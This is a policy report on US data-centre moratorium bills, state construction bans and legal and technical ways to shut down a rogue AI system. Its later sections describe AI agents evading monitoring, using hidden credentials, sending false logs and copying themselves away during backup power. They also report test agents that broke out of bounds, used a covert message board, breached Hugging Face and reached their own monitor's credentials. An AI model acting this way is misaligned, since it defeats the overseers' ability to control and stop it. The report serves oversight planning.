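The Secretary of Energy could issue subpoenas, inspect sites and make future permits depend on compliance, but the bill sets no fines or other penalties. The Secretary would also publish quarterly reports on each site's energy, water, emissions, noise, wages and finances. The reports would not have to include the number of chips or what they compute, so they would be of little use to a regulator trying to enforce a training cap.

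A separate section would ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centres, or for other large-scale AI work, to any country without comparable laws. The ban would cover chips, computers, networking equipment and storage, with no exception for allies. Few countries, if any, now have laws that meet all the conditions, so it would initially apply to nearly the whole world. It would go much further than current American controls, which mainly target China.

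### Its chances in the new Congress

The bill had little support at first. Sanders was its only sponsor in the Senate, and the House version had nine original co-sponsors, all Democrats. Most lawmakers in both parties rejected the idea in March, according to *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (Daly, 2026). By November the House version had 20 co-sponsors, and Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House committee with main responsibility for the bill, had also called for a national moratorium.

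MeriTalk's *Chamber of Progress Urges Congress to Tighten Data Center Rules in 2027* reports that restrictions on data centres were on the ballot in 40 jurisdictions in the November elections and won in virtually all of them. In an NBC exit poll, 76 per cent of voters opposed new data centres in their own communities. These voters do not necessarily want a national ban, but an ABC News poll found that 66 per cent of Americans opposed building more data centres anywhere in the country.

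From January, Democrats will have at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The current bills lapse with the old Congress, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Even if every Democrat voted for a moratorium, it would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes usually needed to end debate. President Trump strongly supports building data centres and would probably veto it. Overriding him would take 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republicans in the House.

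Democrats are also divided. On 19 November, 14 Democratic senators, including their leader, Chuck Schumer, joined Republicans to pass a bill that would ease environmental rules for pipelines and other infrastructure that data centres use. The country's main labour federation supported the bill (Truthdig's *Schumer Gives Trump a Legislative Victory*). Schumer's colleagues re-elected him as leader less than two weeks later.

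Narrower laws are more likely to pass. At least a dozen Democrats in Congress have proposed or endorsed bans on data centres on public land, according to American Journal News' *Dems take first steps to curb data center expansion* (2026). The Chamber of Progress, a technology policy group, wants campuses of 100 megawatts or more to pay the full extra cost of supplying them with electricity, which would still allow companies that could afford it to build.

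### State and local bans

States and cities cannot ban AI, but they control many of the approvals needed to build a data centre. They have used this power in different ways, so their construction bans differ in what they cover and how easy they are to undo.

| Measure | Legal mechanism | What it stops | Duration | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal bill | Act of Congress against the work itself | New and half-built AI sites, and upgrades | Until Congress passes the required laws | Not passed; lapses in January |
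| Maine's LD 307 | State law against accepting or approving applications | Data centres of 20 megawatts or more | Until 1 November 2027 | Failed in April |
| Texas's pause | Governor's directives to the grid operator and state agencies | Some grid connections, later state permits too | Until an audit ends | Audit results due this month |
| New Mexico's plan | Governor's executive order | New large-scale projects | Until the state has new rules | Governor-elect has promised it for her first day |
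| St. Charles, Missouri | City ban | New data centres in the city | One year from August 2025 | Original term has ended |

Maine came closest to a statewide ban by law. LD 307 would have stopped towns and state agencies from considering applications for large data centres while a new council studied their effects. It passed the House by 79 votes to 62 and the Senate by 21 to 13. Governor Janet Mills supported a temporary moratorium but vetoed the bill because it did not exempt a project at a former paper mill in the town of Jay. *Governor Mills Announces Decision on LD 307*, published by her office, quotes her saying that the project "enjoys strong local support". On 29 April the House voted 72 to 65 to override the veto, short of the two thirds needed, and The Maine Monitor reports that the project could go ahead.

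**Texas** acted without a new law. On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, paused Batch Zero, a group of applications that the state's grid operator, ERCOT, was using to decide which large customers it could connect. Requests to connect came to an estimated 474 gigawatts, about five times the grid's peak demand. On 21 September he also told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits to data centres until ERCOT had completed its audit. The second order also affects companies that would avoid the grid by burning gas on site, because they would generally still need an air permit.

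The August pause applied only to "some large data centers", according to KERA News' *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers* (2026). Critics complained that Abbott's measures missed most of the medium-sized projects in the state and had no clear timetable. ERCOT is surveying 247 projects that would draw at least 75 megawatts and 214 that would draw between 25 and 75, so its survey covers more projects than the pause did. Data centres already connected to the grid keep their supply.

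Gina Hinojosa, the Democrat who defeated Abbott, takes office on 19 January. She promises to block all approvals until the legislature passes new protections. Texas Public Radio's *Texas Democrats promised to rein in data centers* (2026) quotes a policy expert who thinks the governor can extend the pause largely on her own authority. But Republicans still control the state Senate, so the terms for ending the pause also depend on them.

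A local ban can be quick to pass but depends on powers the state has granted. St. Charles was one of the first American cities to stop data centre construction for a year. KBIA's *Temporarily banning data centers draws interest from some state, local officials* (2026) reports that commissioners in Hood County, Texas, rejected a similar ban after a state senator threatened legal action and told them they had no authority to impose it. A developer who faces a valid local ban can also try to build in another county.

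### Several motives for one ban

Supporters of a moratorium agree on what to stop, but they disagree on why, and therefore on what would justify starting again.

Electricity prices are the most common complaint about data centres. American data centres used about 183 terawatt-hours in 2024, more than 4 per cent of the country's electricity, and households fear paying for the power lines and generators that new sites need. Water is a more local concern. *The Real Race for an AI Moratorium* (Ruddock, 2025) reports that a Meta data centre uses about a tenth of the water consumed daily in Newton County, Georgia. Companies could meet many of these objections by paying for their own power and using cooling systems that recycle water.

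Residents may object even to a clean and well-funded project if officials agreed to it in secret, so local consent is a separate issue. Hinojosa wants to restrict the confidentiality agreements that hide such deals. A supporter of Maine's moratorium said communities wanted to be in "early and often on the conversation". A ban can protect local consent, but it can also override it, since the town of Jay had a say and wanted its data centre.

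Jobs are an argument both for and against stopping construction. Sanders wants to slow AI partly because he expects it to put people out of work, while building unions want the construction jobs. Hinojosa proposes requiring data centre companies to hire skilled union labour, which would please the building unions but would not help office workers replaced by AI.

The federal bill is unusual in formally addressing AI risk, since Congress would have to provide for safety reviews of AI products before construction could resume. The state measures mostly concern utility bills, water and land. Once a state has acceptable rules on these, its moratorium will have served its purpose and construction can go ahead. People who support a state ban to prevent loss of control over AI would probably lose many allies at that point.

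### What a ban would do to AI

A construction ban would leave existing data centres running, so it would affect AI only gradually, as developers went without the computing power they would otherwise have gained. How much they went without would depend on the ban's wording. If a state froze only new approvals, a great deal of construction could continue. Zeitlin's *What a Bluer Texas Means for Energy and Data Centers* cites an analysis by the research company Modo Energy that puts projects under construction in Texas at about 25 gigawatts. Another 4.6 gigawatts have permits, and about 90 gigawatts exist only as announcements or grid studies. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, the sites under construction could power nearly 18 million H100s if they held nothing else. The federal bill would also stop work on those sites.

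Developers could also keep growing by replacing old chips with more efficient ones. The table below estimates how much this would help a developer whose electricity supply stayed fixed from the start of a ban. It assumes that training compute would otherwise keep doubling every six months and that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, both figures given earlier. It also assumes that work per watt doubles every two years.

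| Rule | Growth in training compute over two years | Growth including better algorithms | Time to reach what two years would have brought without a ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | 16 times | 144 times | 2 years |
| No new buildings, but operators may replace chips | 2 times | 18 times | 3.4 years |
| No new buildings or better chips | None | 9 times | 4.5 years |

On these assumptions, a national ban would delay progress by about 17 months over that stretch if operators could replace their chips, and by two and a half years if they could not. The delay could therefore differ by more than a year depending on how the unclear word "upgrading" is interpreted. The real delay might be shorter, because a developer could move chips from serving customers to training. It might be longer if having fewer chips for experiments slowed the search for better algorithms.

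A ban in one state would do much less, because factories would produce as many AI chips as before and buyers would install them elsewhere. Texas has an unusually large share of planned construction, nearly 30 per cent of the American capacity due to open in 2028, according to an estimate by the research company SemiAnalysis in Heffernan (2026), *Democrats' AI Spending Curtailment*. A complete halt in Texas would remove at most that share of the year's new American capacity, and only if none of it moved elsewhere.

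### Have projects been delayed or moved?

The administrative delay in Texas is clear. ERCOT postponed its review of Batch Zero after Abbott's August order (Walton, 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*). It also has to verify that projects are ready to build before studying how much power each can have, although it had planned to do both at the same time. But these delays need not postpone the opening of a data centre, because some of the projects might never have gone ahead and others may have been waiting for chips or equipment anyway.

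Evidence of relocation is weaker. Tracey Hyatt Bosman, a consultant who helps companies choose sites, said of local restrictions, "They do limit where we are looking" (Broadband Breakfast, *Maine Set to Become First State to Halt New AI Data Centers*, 2026). Her comment shows that at least one adviser takes the bans into account, but not that any project has moved. Elon Musk responded to the Texas result by saying that data centres in space looked attractive, which is even weaker evidence of relocation.

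Investors expect the moratorium to have some effect. In the days after the election, shares in the data centre developer CoreWeave fell by almost 19 per cent and those of Sterling Infrastructure, a Texas construction company, by 32 per cent. These falls reflect forecasts about profits, and traders may also have been reacting to other news. Brandt Vermillion of Modo Energy thinks the industry should worry more about shortages of chips and other supplies than about Hinojosa's moratorium if she exempts projects with permits. If he is right, a pause in Texas could delay many buildings without reducing the number of AI chips in use.

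The federal bill would make moving abroad harder than a state ban would, because it includes export controls. A company could not send its American chips to a new data centre in Canada or the Gulf unless the host country had adopted comparable laws. Without the export controls, a national moratorium would encourage companies to do this. Foreign developers could still use Chinese-made chips, and chips exported before the law took effect would remain where they were.

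### Time and bargaining power

Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez present their bill as a way to "give democracy a chance to catch up" (Sen. Bernie Sanders's office's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026)). On the estimates above, a strictly enforced national ban would give lawmakers a year or more. That is enough time to pass a law or set up an agency, but may not be enough to solve the scientific problem of controlling a highly capable AI. The time would be wasted if Congress remained deadlocked.

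The argument about bargaining power is stronger. Companies can keep building while Congress does nothing, so they gain from delay. Under a moratorium with no end date, they would need Congress to pass safety rules to build again. Their lobbyists would have a reason to help write those rules, but just as much reason to push for repeal.

Texas is a small example of this. Abbott used the pause to demand information from developers about water, subsidies, ownership and electricity. Companies that wanted a connection had good reason to answer. He also proposed making data centres pay for the electrical infrastructure they need. But the bargaining so far has been over local costs, and none of the survey topics listed by KERA News concerns the safety of the models the data centres will train.

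Politicians can also use their bargaining power to get a weak deal. Micaela Lara Cadena, a New Mexico state representative, proposed a moratorium in July, and colleagues told her it was "dead on arrival". By December the incoming governor and the head of the House finance committee supported one. Lara Cadena worries that politicians who helped bring in Project Jupiter, a huge campus for Oracle and OpenAI, have joined the campaign to dilute the rules that follow (KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (2026)).

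### Would a ban help China?

Doug Burgum, the US interior secretary, says that a moratorium would amount to waving a "surrender flag" to China. Senator John Fetterman, a Democrat, likewise wrote that he refused "to help hand the lead in AI to China." A moratorium would limit American developers to roughly their current sites, while Chinese companies could build as many as they liked.

Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez reply that their export ban would stop a global race, since it would deny American hardware to countries without similar safeguards. The ban would be a serious obstacle for most countries, but would matter less to China, which already restricts imports of Nvidia's chips. It might also push countries that now buy American chips towards Chinese suppliers.

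The bill's findings cite Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic as supporters of slowing down, but both said they would favour this if other countries slowed down too. The bill contains no agreement with China and no provision for inspections there. Its only means of putting pressure on China is to cut off its supply of chips, which China has been reluctant to buy.

Still, Burgum's comparison with surrender is exaggerated. The MIRI team's estimate that China would catch up in about six months assumed that the United States had stopped all AI development. Under a construction ban, American companies could keep improving their algorithms and using their existing data centres, which have a much better supply of advanced chips than China's. China would therefore narrow the gap more slowly, especially if American operators could replace old chips. How long the lead lasted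 would depend largely on how fast China could make its own chips.

### Ordinary computing and democratic control

Data centre companies also object that a ban would harm computing unrelated to AI. Maine's bill was open to this criticism because it covered every data centre above a certain size, whatever its use. The federal test for dense racks or liquid cooling would spare many conventional sites, but it would cover some new ones that run ordinary services on efficient modern equipment. Existing services would stay online under either measure, but cloud computing would gradually become more expensive as AI companies competed with everyone else for a fixed amount of space.

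Those higher prices would be good for companies that already own large data centres. Google and Microsoft could continue to rent out what they have, while a small rival would find it hard to catch up if nobody could build. *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution*, published in the socialist magazine *Jacobin*, argues that moratoria would probably increase the concentration of wealth that they are meant to prevent. It compares them to neighbours' efforts to block building projects, and calls for public control over how AI develops.

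Supporters can fairly reply that a vote on a local data centre is one of the few direct choices people have had about AI, and that the federal bill would require national AI laws before construction resumes. The objection is therefore much stronger against the state bans. A county board can judge noise, traffic and water, but it has no special knowledge of whether a model is safe, and the model will affect people far outside the county. The board can also do little about an existing data centre beyond enforcing permits and local rules.

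## Switching off a data centre in an emergency

A construction ban leaves existing data centres running, so a government would still need a way to stop a dangerous AI system operating in one of them. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) examined how American officials could do this by cutting the electricity, which looks like the simplest method. It concluded that neither federal nor state authorities could lawfully cut the power quickly, and that backup power might keep the machines running even if someone did.

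They considered only sites in the United States that run leading models for users. These are more numerous and less visible than training sites.

### Six steps from monitoring to a power cut

Colgan and colleagues list the possible responses in order of escalation, with cutting the power last because it is the most disruptive and least precise.

| Step | Who acts | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
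| 1. Monitor the system | The developer, or the company using the model | The AI hides its activity, or nobody watches closely enough |
| 2. Disconnect it voluntarily and revoke its credentials | The developer or cloud provider | The AI has passwords, digital keys or accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | The developer | Copies already run on machines the developer does not control |
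| 4. Close the facility | The data centre operator | The operator refuses, cannot be reached or has been compromised |
| 5. Force a network disconnection | Internet carriers, exchange points, the operator of a shared site | Many private companies have to act, and one missed link is enough to defeat them |
| 6. Cut the grid power | The electricity company, grid operator or government | Backup power takes over, or the AI uses computers abroad |

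The first three steps depend mostly on the developer. Axios reports that companies are experimenting with layers of protection that detect suspicious behaviour, stop agents and shut down the resources they need. But Colgan and colleagues see signs in test results that agents may already be able to evade monitoring. Agents have also obtained and used credentials that their operators didn't know about.

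Closing the facility is physically the most reliable step, because the operator can switch off the generators as well as the grid supply. If the operator refuses, a court could order it to comply. Colgan and colleagues consider a court order the realistic way to force a shutdown, although it takes time. They call cutting the grid supply "at best a weak backstop".

Disconnecting one data centre is a far smaller job than shutting down the whole internet. But a large site may have links to several carriers, and the government would need authority over all of them. Colgan and colleagues describe the available legal powers as unsuitable, untested or both, which is consistent with the doubts about the president's emergency powers over private networks.

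### When a power cut would help

In an emergency that threatened civilisation, officials might ignore the legal obstacles. But a power cut would probably achieve nothing if an agent could move to other machines faster than people could detect it and issue an order. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. A power cut is a response to the first kind.

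Colgan and colleagues therefore concentrate on a moderately dangerous system running on machines that investigators can identify. In their invented example, a mid-sized firm licenses a leading developer's model, trains it further for commercial cyber operations, and runs it in rented space at a shared data centre. Over several weeks, the resulting agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities. It creates new credentials under the firm's billing account and extracts payments disguised as consulting fees.

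The developer cannot stop this agent, because the licence gave it no control over the modified model or the hardware. The firm could stop it but sees nothing wrong, because the agent sends it false logs. The data centre operator could switch off the firm's machines, but it would first have to believe outsiders over a paying customer whose records look normal.

The earlier steps can fail because the developer is unwilling or unable to act, because the AI has turned the developer's own monitoring and credentials against it, or because people cannot agree in time that they have lost control. A capable AI might cause all of these failures by deceiving, persuading or threatening the people in charge.

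This matters to the best argument for using electricity as a safeguard. The forum essay *There may be powerful AI safety levers in the energy sector* concedes that control over power supply would be imperfect, but argues that it would fail for different reasons from controls on software, laboratories or chips. Suppose three safeguards each fail one time in five. All three would fail together less than 1 per cent of the time if their failures were independent, but 20 per cent of the time if an AI that could defeat one could defeat them all.

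Cutting the electricity probably adds some independence, as long as people can operate the switches by hand. An AI that has corrupted a company's logs has no direct control over an engineer at a substation. But it could still keep that engineer from being told which building to disconnect, which would remove much of the independence.

### Backup generators and private power plants

Colgan and colleagues identify five ways an order to cut the power could fail. They emphasise backup power, the difficulty of finding the machines, and several legal and institutional uncertainties.

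Backup power is the most straightforward obstacle, because a data centre cut off from the grid to stop an AI could keep its chips running on its own supply. In two recent events, data centres lost their grid connections and kept running this way. The US government relies on this backup capacity. During a heatwave in July 2026, the Energy Department told data centres on the East Coast to use their backup generators so that households could have more electricity for air conditioning (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*).

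Even a short period on backup power could be enough for an AI to escape. In the earlier example of a one-terabyte model and a fast connection, sending a copy took about 13 minutes. At that rate, an AI at a site with a day's fuel could send more than 100 copies, one after another. Cutting only the grid supply would warn the AI and leave it running on backup power, so authorities should cut the network connections before the electricity or at the same time.

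Some sites generate much of their own electricity all the time. Gaffney reports in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* that dozens of temporary gas turbines power the expansion of SpaceXAI's data centres. In New Mexico, a 2025 amendment allows private power networks of 20 megawatts or more, and exempts them from state regulation unless they seek to sell electricity to a public utility.

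The amendment cleared the way for Project Jupiter, the Oracle and OpenAI campus. Kristina Ortez, who co-wrote the bill that contained it, thought it would help hospitals, schools and fire departments. She told Guzman (2026), in *How a law to allow microgrids made way*, that she felt "hoodwinked". If a campus supplies all its own electricity, no electricity company can disconnect it, so officials would have to stop its fuel supply or send someone to turn off the generators.

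Companies build private power plants largely because the grid cannot connect their data centres soon enough. Rules that protect households from the cost of new power lines may encourage more private plants, which would make a remote power cut less useful. A government that still wanted to be able to cut the power could require every large site to have a manual switch that disconnects all its power sources, with a procedure for emergency services to reach it.

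### The missing legal power

Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug* (2026) explains that American electricity law does not provide for suddenly disconnecting an industrial site, or for a danger inside a data centre that affects people thousands of miles away. Officials might eventually get a court order, but the agent could copy itself elsewhere while they waited.

Regulators can write disconnection rules when they foresee the need. In November 2026, Oregon's utility commission authorised the electricity company Pacific Power to reduce or cut the supply to data centres first when heat or snow overloads the grid, according to Kiến Thức's *Oregon buộc trung tâm dữ liệu AI tự trả 100% tiền điện* (2026), a Vietnamese news report. The measure should take effect on 1 January 2027. It concerns electricity shortages, so a rogue AI alone would not trigger it, but legislators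 could add that as a second trigger to rules of this type.

Someone would have to decide who could switch off a data centre, on what evidence, and who would compensate the site's other customers after a false alarm. Colgan and colleagues argue that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out that decision.

Britain has a broader power that might apply to a data centre. Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets the government make emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare and existing laws would be too slow or too weak. Such damage includes disruption of energy supplies or communications. The regulations can prohibit activities and requisition property. They lapse after seven days unless both Houses of Parliament approve them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can then make new ones.

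The Act does not mention AI or data centres, so ministers would have to show that closing one was necessary and proportionate. They have been reluctant to use Part 2 even in a grave emergency, and when COVID-19 arrived in 2020 they asked Parliament for a new law instead. The advantage of Part 2 over the American position is that ministers could give orders directly to the data centre's operator and cover the generators and network links in the same regulations.

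### The attack on Hugging Face

The six steps were partly tested in July 2026, when AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported an intrusion "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". The company did not yet know whose system it was. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing their ability to carry out cyberattacks.

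OpenAI had seen warning signs well before the attack. It later wrote that in late May one of its teams noticed an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet when it was not supposed to. The leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July did not know about the board or understand why messages between agents mattered. The security team blocked one route agents had used to gain extra privileges, removed exposed credentials and later rebuilt a server, which happened to erase the board. OpenAI then resumed its tests.

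On 11 July the agents attacked Hugging Face. They ran their own code on 41 of its production servers, took full control of at least one machine, and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The agents also broke into OpenAI's internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets. Some of these were credentials for sensors in OpenAI's security monitoring tool, so the agents had gained access to part of the system meant to monitor them.

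Hugging Face detected the attack largely with its own AI tools. It ended the intrusion two days later, with help from a Chinese open-weight model, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. According to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*, the company closed the weaknesses that let the agents run code, removed the attackers, rebuilt the affected systems and replaced the stolen credentials. It also brought in outside investigators and informed the police.

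On the ladder, these measures correspond to monitoring and revoking credentials, although the victim took them rather than the developer. They ended the intrusion at Hugging Face but did not stop the agents. On 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI's agents identified a recently published flaw in a machine underlying their own testing environment. Only OpenAI could shut down the model, and Hugging Face could not ask it to until about ten days after the attack, when it learned that OpenAI was responsible.

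None of the containment measures Hugging Face reported involved closing a data centre or cutting its power. A power cut at Hugging Face would have stopped a service that many developers use and left the agents running at OpenAI. A cut at the right OpenAI site might have stopped them, but outsiders could not have known which site that was. The incident therefore provides little evidence about whether a power cut works, but it does show how late anyone would know where to use one.

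OpenAI's response also shows how a company can act on each warning and still miss the danger. Revoking the exposed credentials on 5 July removed the access that the security team knew about, but the agents could still coordinate and find new routes. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims that the safeguards on the company's public products would have flagged the attack as unsafe. If so, a test with those safeguards might have ended much sooner, but the claim is the company's own judgement after the fact. OpenAI's plans include tighter network limits, closer monitoring of models' reasoning and a more centralised response to incidents.

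Only part of this account has been independently checked. OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse only the events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period includes the attack, but not the May warnings, the response to the 5 July incident or the agents' discovery on 19 July.

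Hugging Face recommends keeping an AI model in-house for investigations, so that defenders do not depend on a hosted service or have to send it sensitive evidence. Closing all the large AI data centres in an emergency would also cut defenders off from hosted models. Organisations with a model on their own machines could keep using it, but a rogue AI that had copied itself to similar machines could also keep running.

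### Knowing whom to stop

Participants in the RAND exercise faced the same problem of attribution when they advised the president during a global cyberattack. Smith and colleagues found that participants favoured very different and incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, a rogue AI or someone else. A government that blamed China might threaten retaliation when it most needed China's help to find the copies of an AI.

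Many participants thought current capabilities were insufficient for an attack on that scale. They feared that a rogue AI, if one was responsible, might already have spread through too many systems for an effective response. They prioritised faster analysis of AI and cyberattacks, more resilient infrastructure, and a detailed plan written before the crisis. The exercise ran only four times and recorded what people said they would do, so it is better evidence of which decisions they would find hard than of what would work.

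The real attack gives some support to their first priority. Hugging Face found out within days that an AI had broken in, but only OpenAI's confirmation established whose it was. Developers could shorten this delay by giving each test agent a traceable identity and publishing a 24-hour contact. An agent trying to hide might remove its identifying marks, but the network addresses it used and the timing of its activity could still help a developer recognise it.

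Officials also need to agree on when control has been lost. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes seven indicators, including covert scheming, manipulation of people, deception and attempts to avoid shutdown. Agreeing on indicators beforehand could prevent a long argument during an emergency, provided the people who notice them report to the people who can act. At OpenAI in May, what had been observed did not reach the decision-makers.

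### The AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, is the bill that comes closest to the third step of the ladder. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI publicly linked its tests to the attack. Like the moratorium bill, it will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first.

The sponsors' draft, U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would cover a company that meets three conditions:

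- It operates an AI system whose development used computing worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices.
- It offers that system to others through an online service or similar interface.
- It and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from that system in the previous calendar year.

The first condition is a compute threshold expressed in dollars. If renting an H100 costs $2.50 an hour, $100 million buys 40 million hours. At 30 per cent of full speed, that is about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly twice the estimate for GPT-4. If rental prices halved, the same $100 million would buy twice as much compute, so the threshold would exempt larger training runs as prices fell. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of the Department of Homeland Security, would update the definitions every year and could correct for this.

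Covered companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off users' access, suspend risky accounts and shut the system down. The department would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its abilities or returning to an earlier version. These options are useful because an abrupt shutdown could itself endanger hospitals or utilities that had come to rely on the model. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) warns that operators of American critical infrastructure are adopting AI faster than they are learning to manage the risks.

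A company would have 15 days to report a "covered incident" after learning of it. The term includes:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the AI down;
- unintended behaviour that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million of damage;
- concealment by the AI of its abilities, intentions or actions from monitoring;
- a loss of control, in which the AI pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

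The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a proportionate response to such an incident, up to a full shutdown, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would have to preserve the model weights and technical records, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it had obeyed the order, which government inspectors would then verify. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but this would not suspend the order. It could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days.

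Public descriptions of the bill differ on when the department could act. Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm", while Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* describes one that applies when a deployed model causes such harm. The draft falls between the two, because it requires an incident to have occurred but counts concealment from monitoring as an incident, even if nobody has been hurt. Officials could therefore act early if they learned of the concealment.

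Defying an emergency order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion earns about $137 million a day, so the fine alone might not persuade it to switch off its main product. The government could also ask a federal court to enforce compliance, but that would bring back the delay that worries Colgan and colleagues.

This bill requires a working off switch, which deals with implementation as well as authority, so their complaint about current proposals applies less to it than to others. But the bill still would not deal with their invented example. The mid-sized firm would probably not earn $500 million from its modified model, so it would not be covered. The original developer might be covered, but it has no control over the firm's copy. The department must consider how developers distribute the weights, so it could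 perhaps require them to keep a way to stop models they license to others. If a model's weights are free to download, no rule can give the developer that control back.

### Would the bill have covered the July attack?

The draft bill excludes any event during "red-teaming or other structured testing", meaning deliberate attempts to find a system's weaknesses. OpenAI (2026) described the Hugging Face attack as an incident "during model evaluation", so on a simple reading the bill would not have applied to it. Fox News' *AI kill switch bill could shut down rogue models* also distinguishes the incidents in the bill from the one at OpenAI.

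The government could reasonably reply that the draft defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", and that a test is no longer controlled once the system is running code on another company's servers. On this reading, the exemption covers the agents' behaviour inside OpenAI's test but not their attack on Hugging Face. However, the draft does not define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could argue that the whole episode came from a structured test.

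A second difficulty is that the draft may not cover unreleased models. OpenAI would presumably be a covered company because of the products it sells, and an unreleased model could meet the $100 million computing test. But the draft ties a company's duties to "such technology", which on a strict reading means the system that it offers to customers and that earned the $500 million. That reading would exclude a model still in testing, which has no customers or revenue, though a court might treat the model as a new version of an existing product.

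Even if the bill had applied, it would probably not have shortened the attack. If OpenAI had first understood its role on 21 July, the 15 days would have run until 5 August, more than three weeks after the intrusion. The department could have ordered a shutdown sooner, but only after learning which company to address. The reporting rule would be more useful for preventing a second incident, because a report on the May warnings might have exposed the message board. But those warnings also came from testing, so the same exclusion could have applied to them.

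Congressman Ted Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages* nevertheless uses this attack, and three in which Anthropic's models broke into outside companies during tests, as the main argument for a kill switch. The draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, so its drafters may not have considered tests that affect outside systems. Congress could fix the mismatch by ending the exclusion as soon as a test affects an outside system, and by explicitly covering large developers' unreleased models.

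### Chips that stop without a licence

All the measures so far require someone to reach the right company or building in time. Chips that need a renewable licence would reverse this, because they would stop unless someone acted. The lapsing licences that Sastry and colleagues describe might work as follows:

1. The manufacturer stores a verification key in each chip, which lets the chip recognise genuine licences but not create them.
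2. The licensing authority signs a licence for that chip, valid for a set time or number of operations.
3. The chip checks the signature and counts down as it works.
4. If no new licence arrives before the count reaches zero, the chip stops or runs very slowly.

A rogue AI could block an ordinary stop command by cutting the chip off from the network. This would not work against a chip licensed for a fixed number of operations, because the chip would stop once it had used them up. Limiting operations rather than time also means the chip does not need a trustworthy clock. An H100 running at 30 per cent of full speed would use up a licence for 10²⁰ operations in about four days, although an AI could make the licence last longer by working more slowly.

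Shorter licences would stop a rogue AI sooner but leave honest users more exposed to outages. Suppose licences last seven days and each chip renews daily. If the licensing service broke down, honest users could continue for at least six days, but so could chips running a rogue AI if the authority refused to renew their licences. One-hour licences would stop the AI within an hour, but an outage as long as Microsoft's in November would stop every licensed chip in the world.

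Licences would carry the same risk of attack that Sastry et al. and Nvidia see in any remote switch. An AI that stole the signing keys could renew the licences on its own chips while blocking everyone else's, including those of the people trying to stop it. A government could misuse the system less visibly, by delaying renewals for a company that had criticised it.

Sharing the signing power among several independent organisations would reduce these risks. If each licence needs signatures from any three of five organisations, an attacker must obtain three keys to forge one, or disable three organisations to block renewals. If all five must sign, forging a licence takes five keys, but a single organisation can shut down the chips by refusing or going offline. Three of five is a better compromise for a system that millions of users depend on. Public records of every refusal and a quick appeal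 to a court would help expose political misuse.

None of this would work on chips that lack the feature or whose owners have removed it. An owner with physical access could easily remove a licence check that runs in replaceable software, so the check would have to be part of the hardware. Congress has shown little interest in that, since the House committee's version of the Chip Security Act left it out.

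If every new AI chip needed a licence from now on, licensed chips would make up about half of all computing capacity after one year and 90 per cent after three, assuming deliveries double every year and chips last five years. But the unlicensed chips still in use after three years would provide about 77 per cent as much capacity as all the chips in use today, and a rogue AI would have a strong reason to run on them.

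## Where compute limits can replace an internet shutdown, and where they cannot

Limits on compute could contain a rogue AI as effectively as an internet shutdown in some cases, depending mainly on where its copies are running. If they all run on machines whose owners the authorities can identify and reach, switching off those machines works better than shutting down the internet and harms far fewer people. If they run on thousands of machines with different owners, or in a country that refuses to help, limits on compute can at most reduce the number of copies.

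The table compares three measures in five cases. Compute limits are rules on who may obtain or use chips, such as export controls, training caps and checks on cloud customers. A site shutdown switches off particular machines. Network disconnection ranges from cutting one building's links to shutting down the whole internet. The ratings are judgements made on the assumption that somebody has already recognised the danger.

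| Case | Measure | Speed | Completeness | Collateral harm | Cooperation needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned training run | Compute limits | Act before the run starts | High for large runs, low for small ones | Lost research | Countries with large clusters |
| Planned training run | Site shutdown | Hours, or weeks through a court | High for that site | Low if the site only trains | Operator or court |
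| Planned training run | Cutting the site's links | Hours | Very low, as training continues | Low | Operator or carriers |
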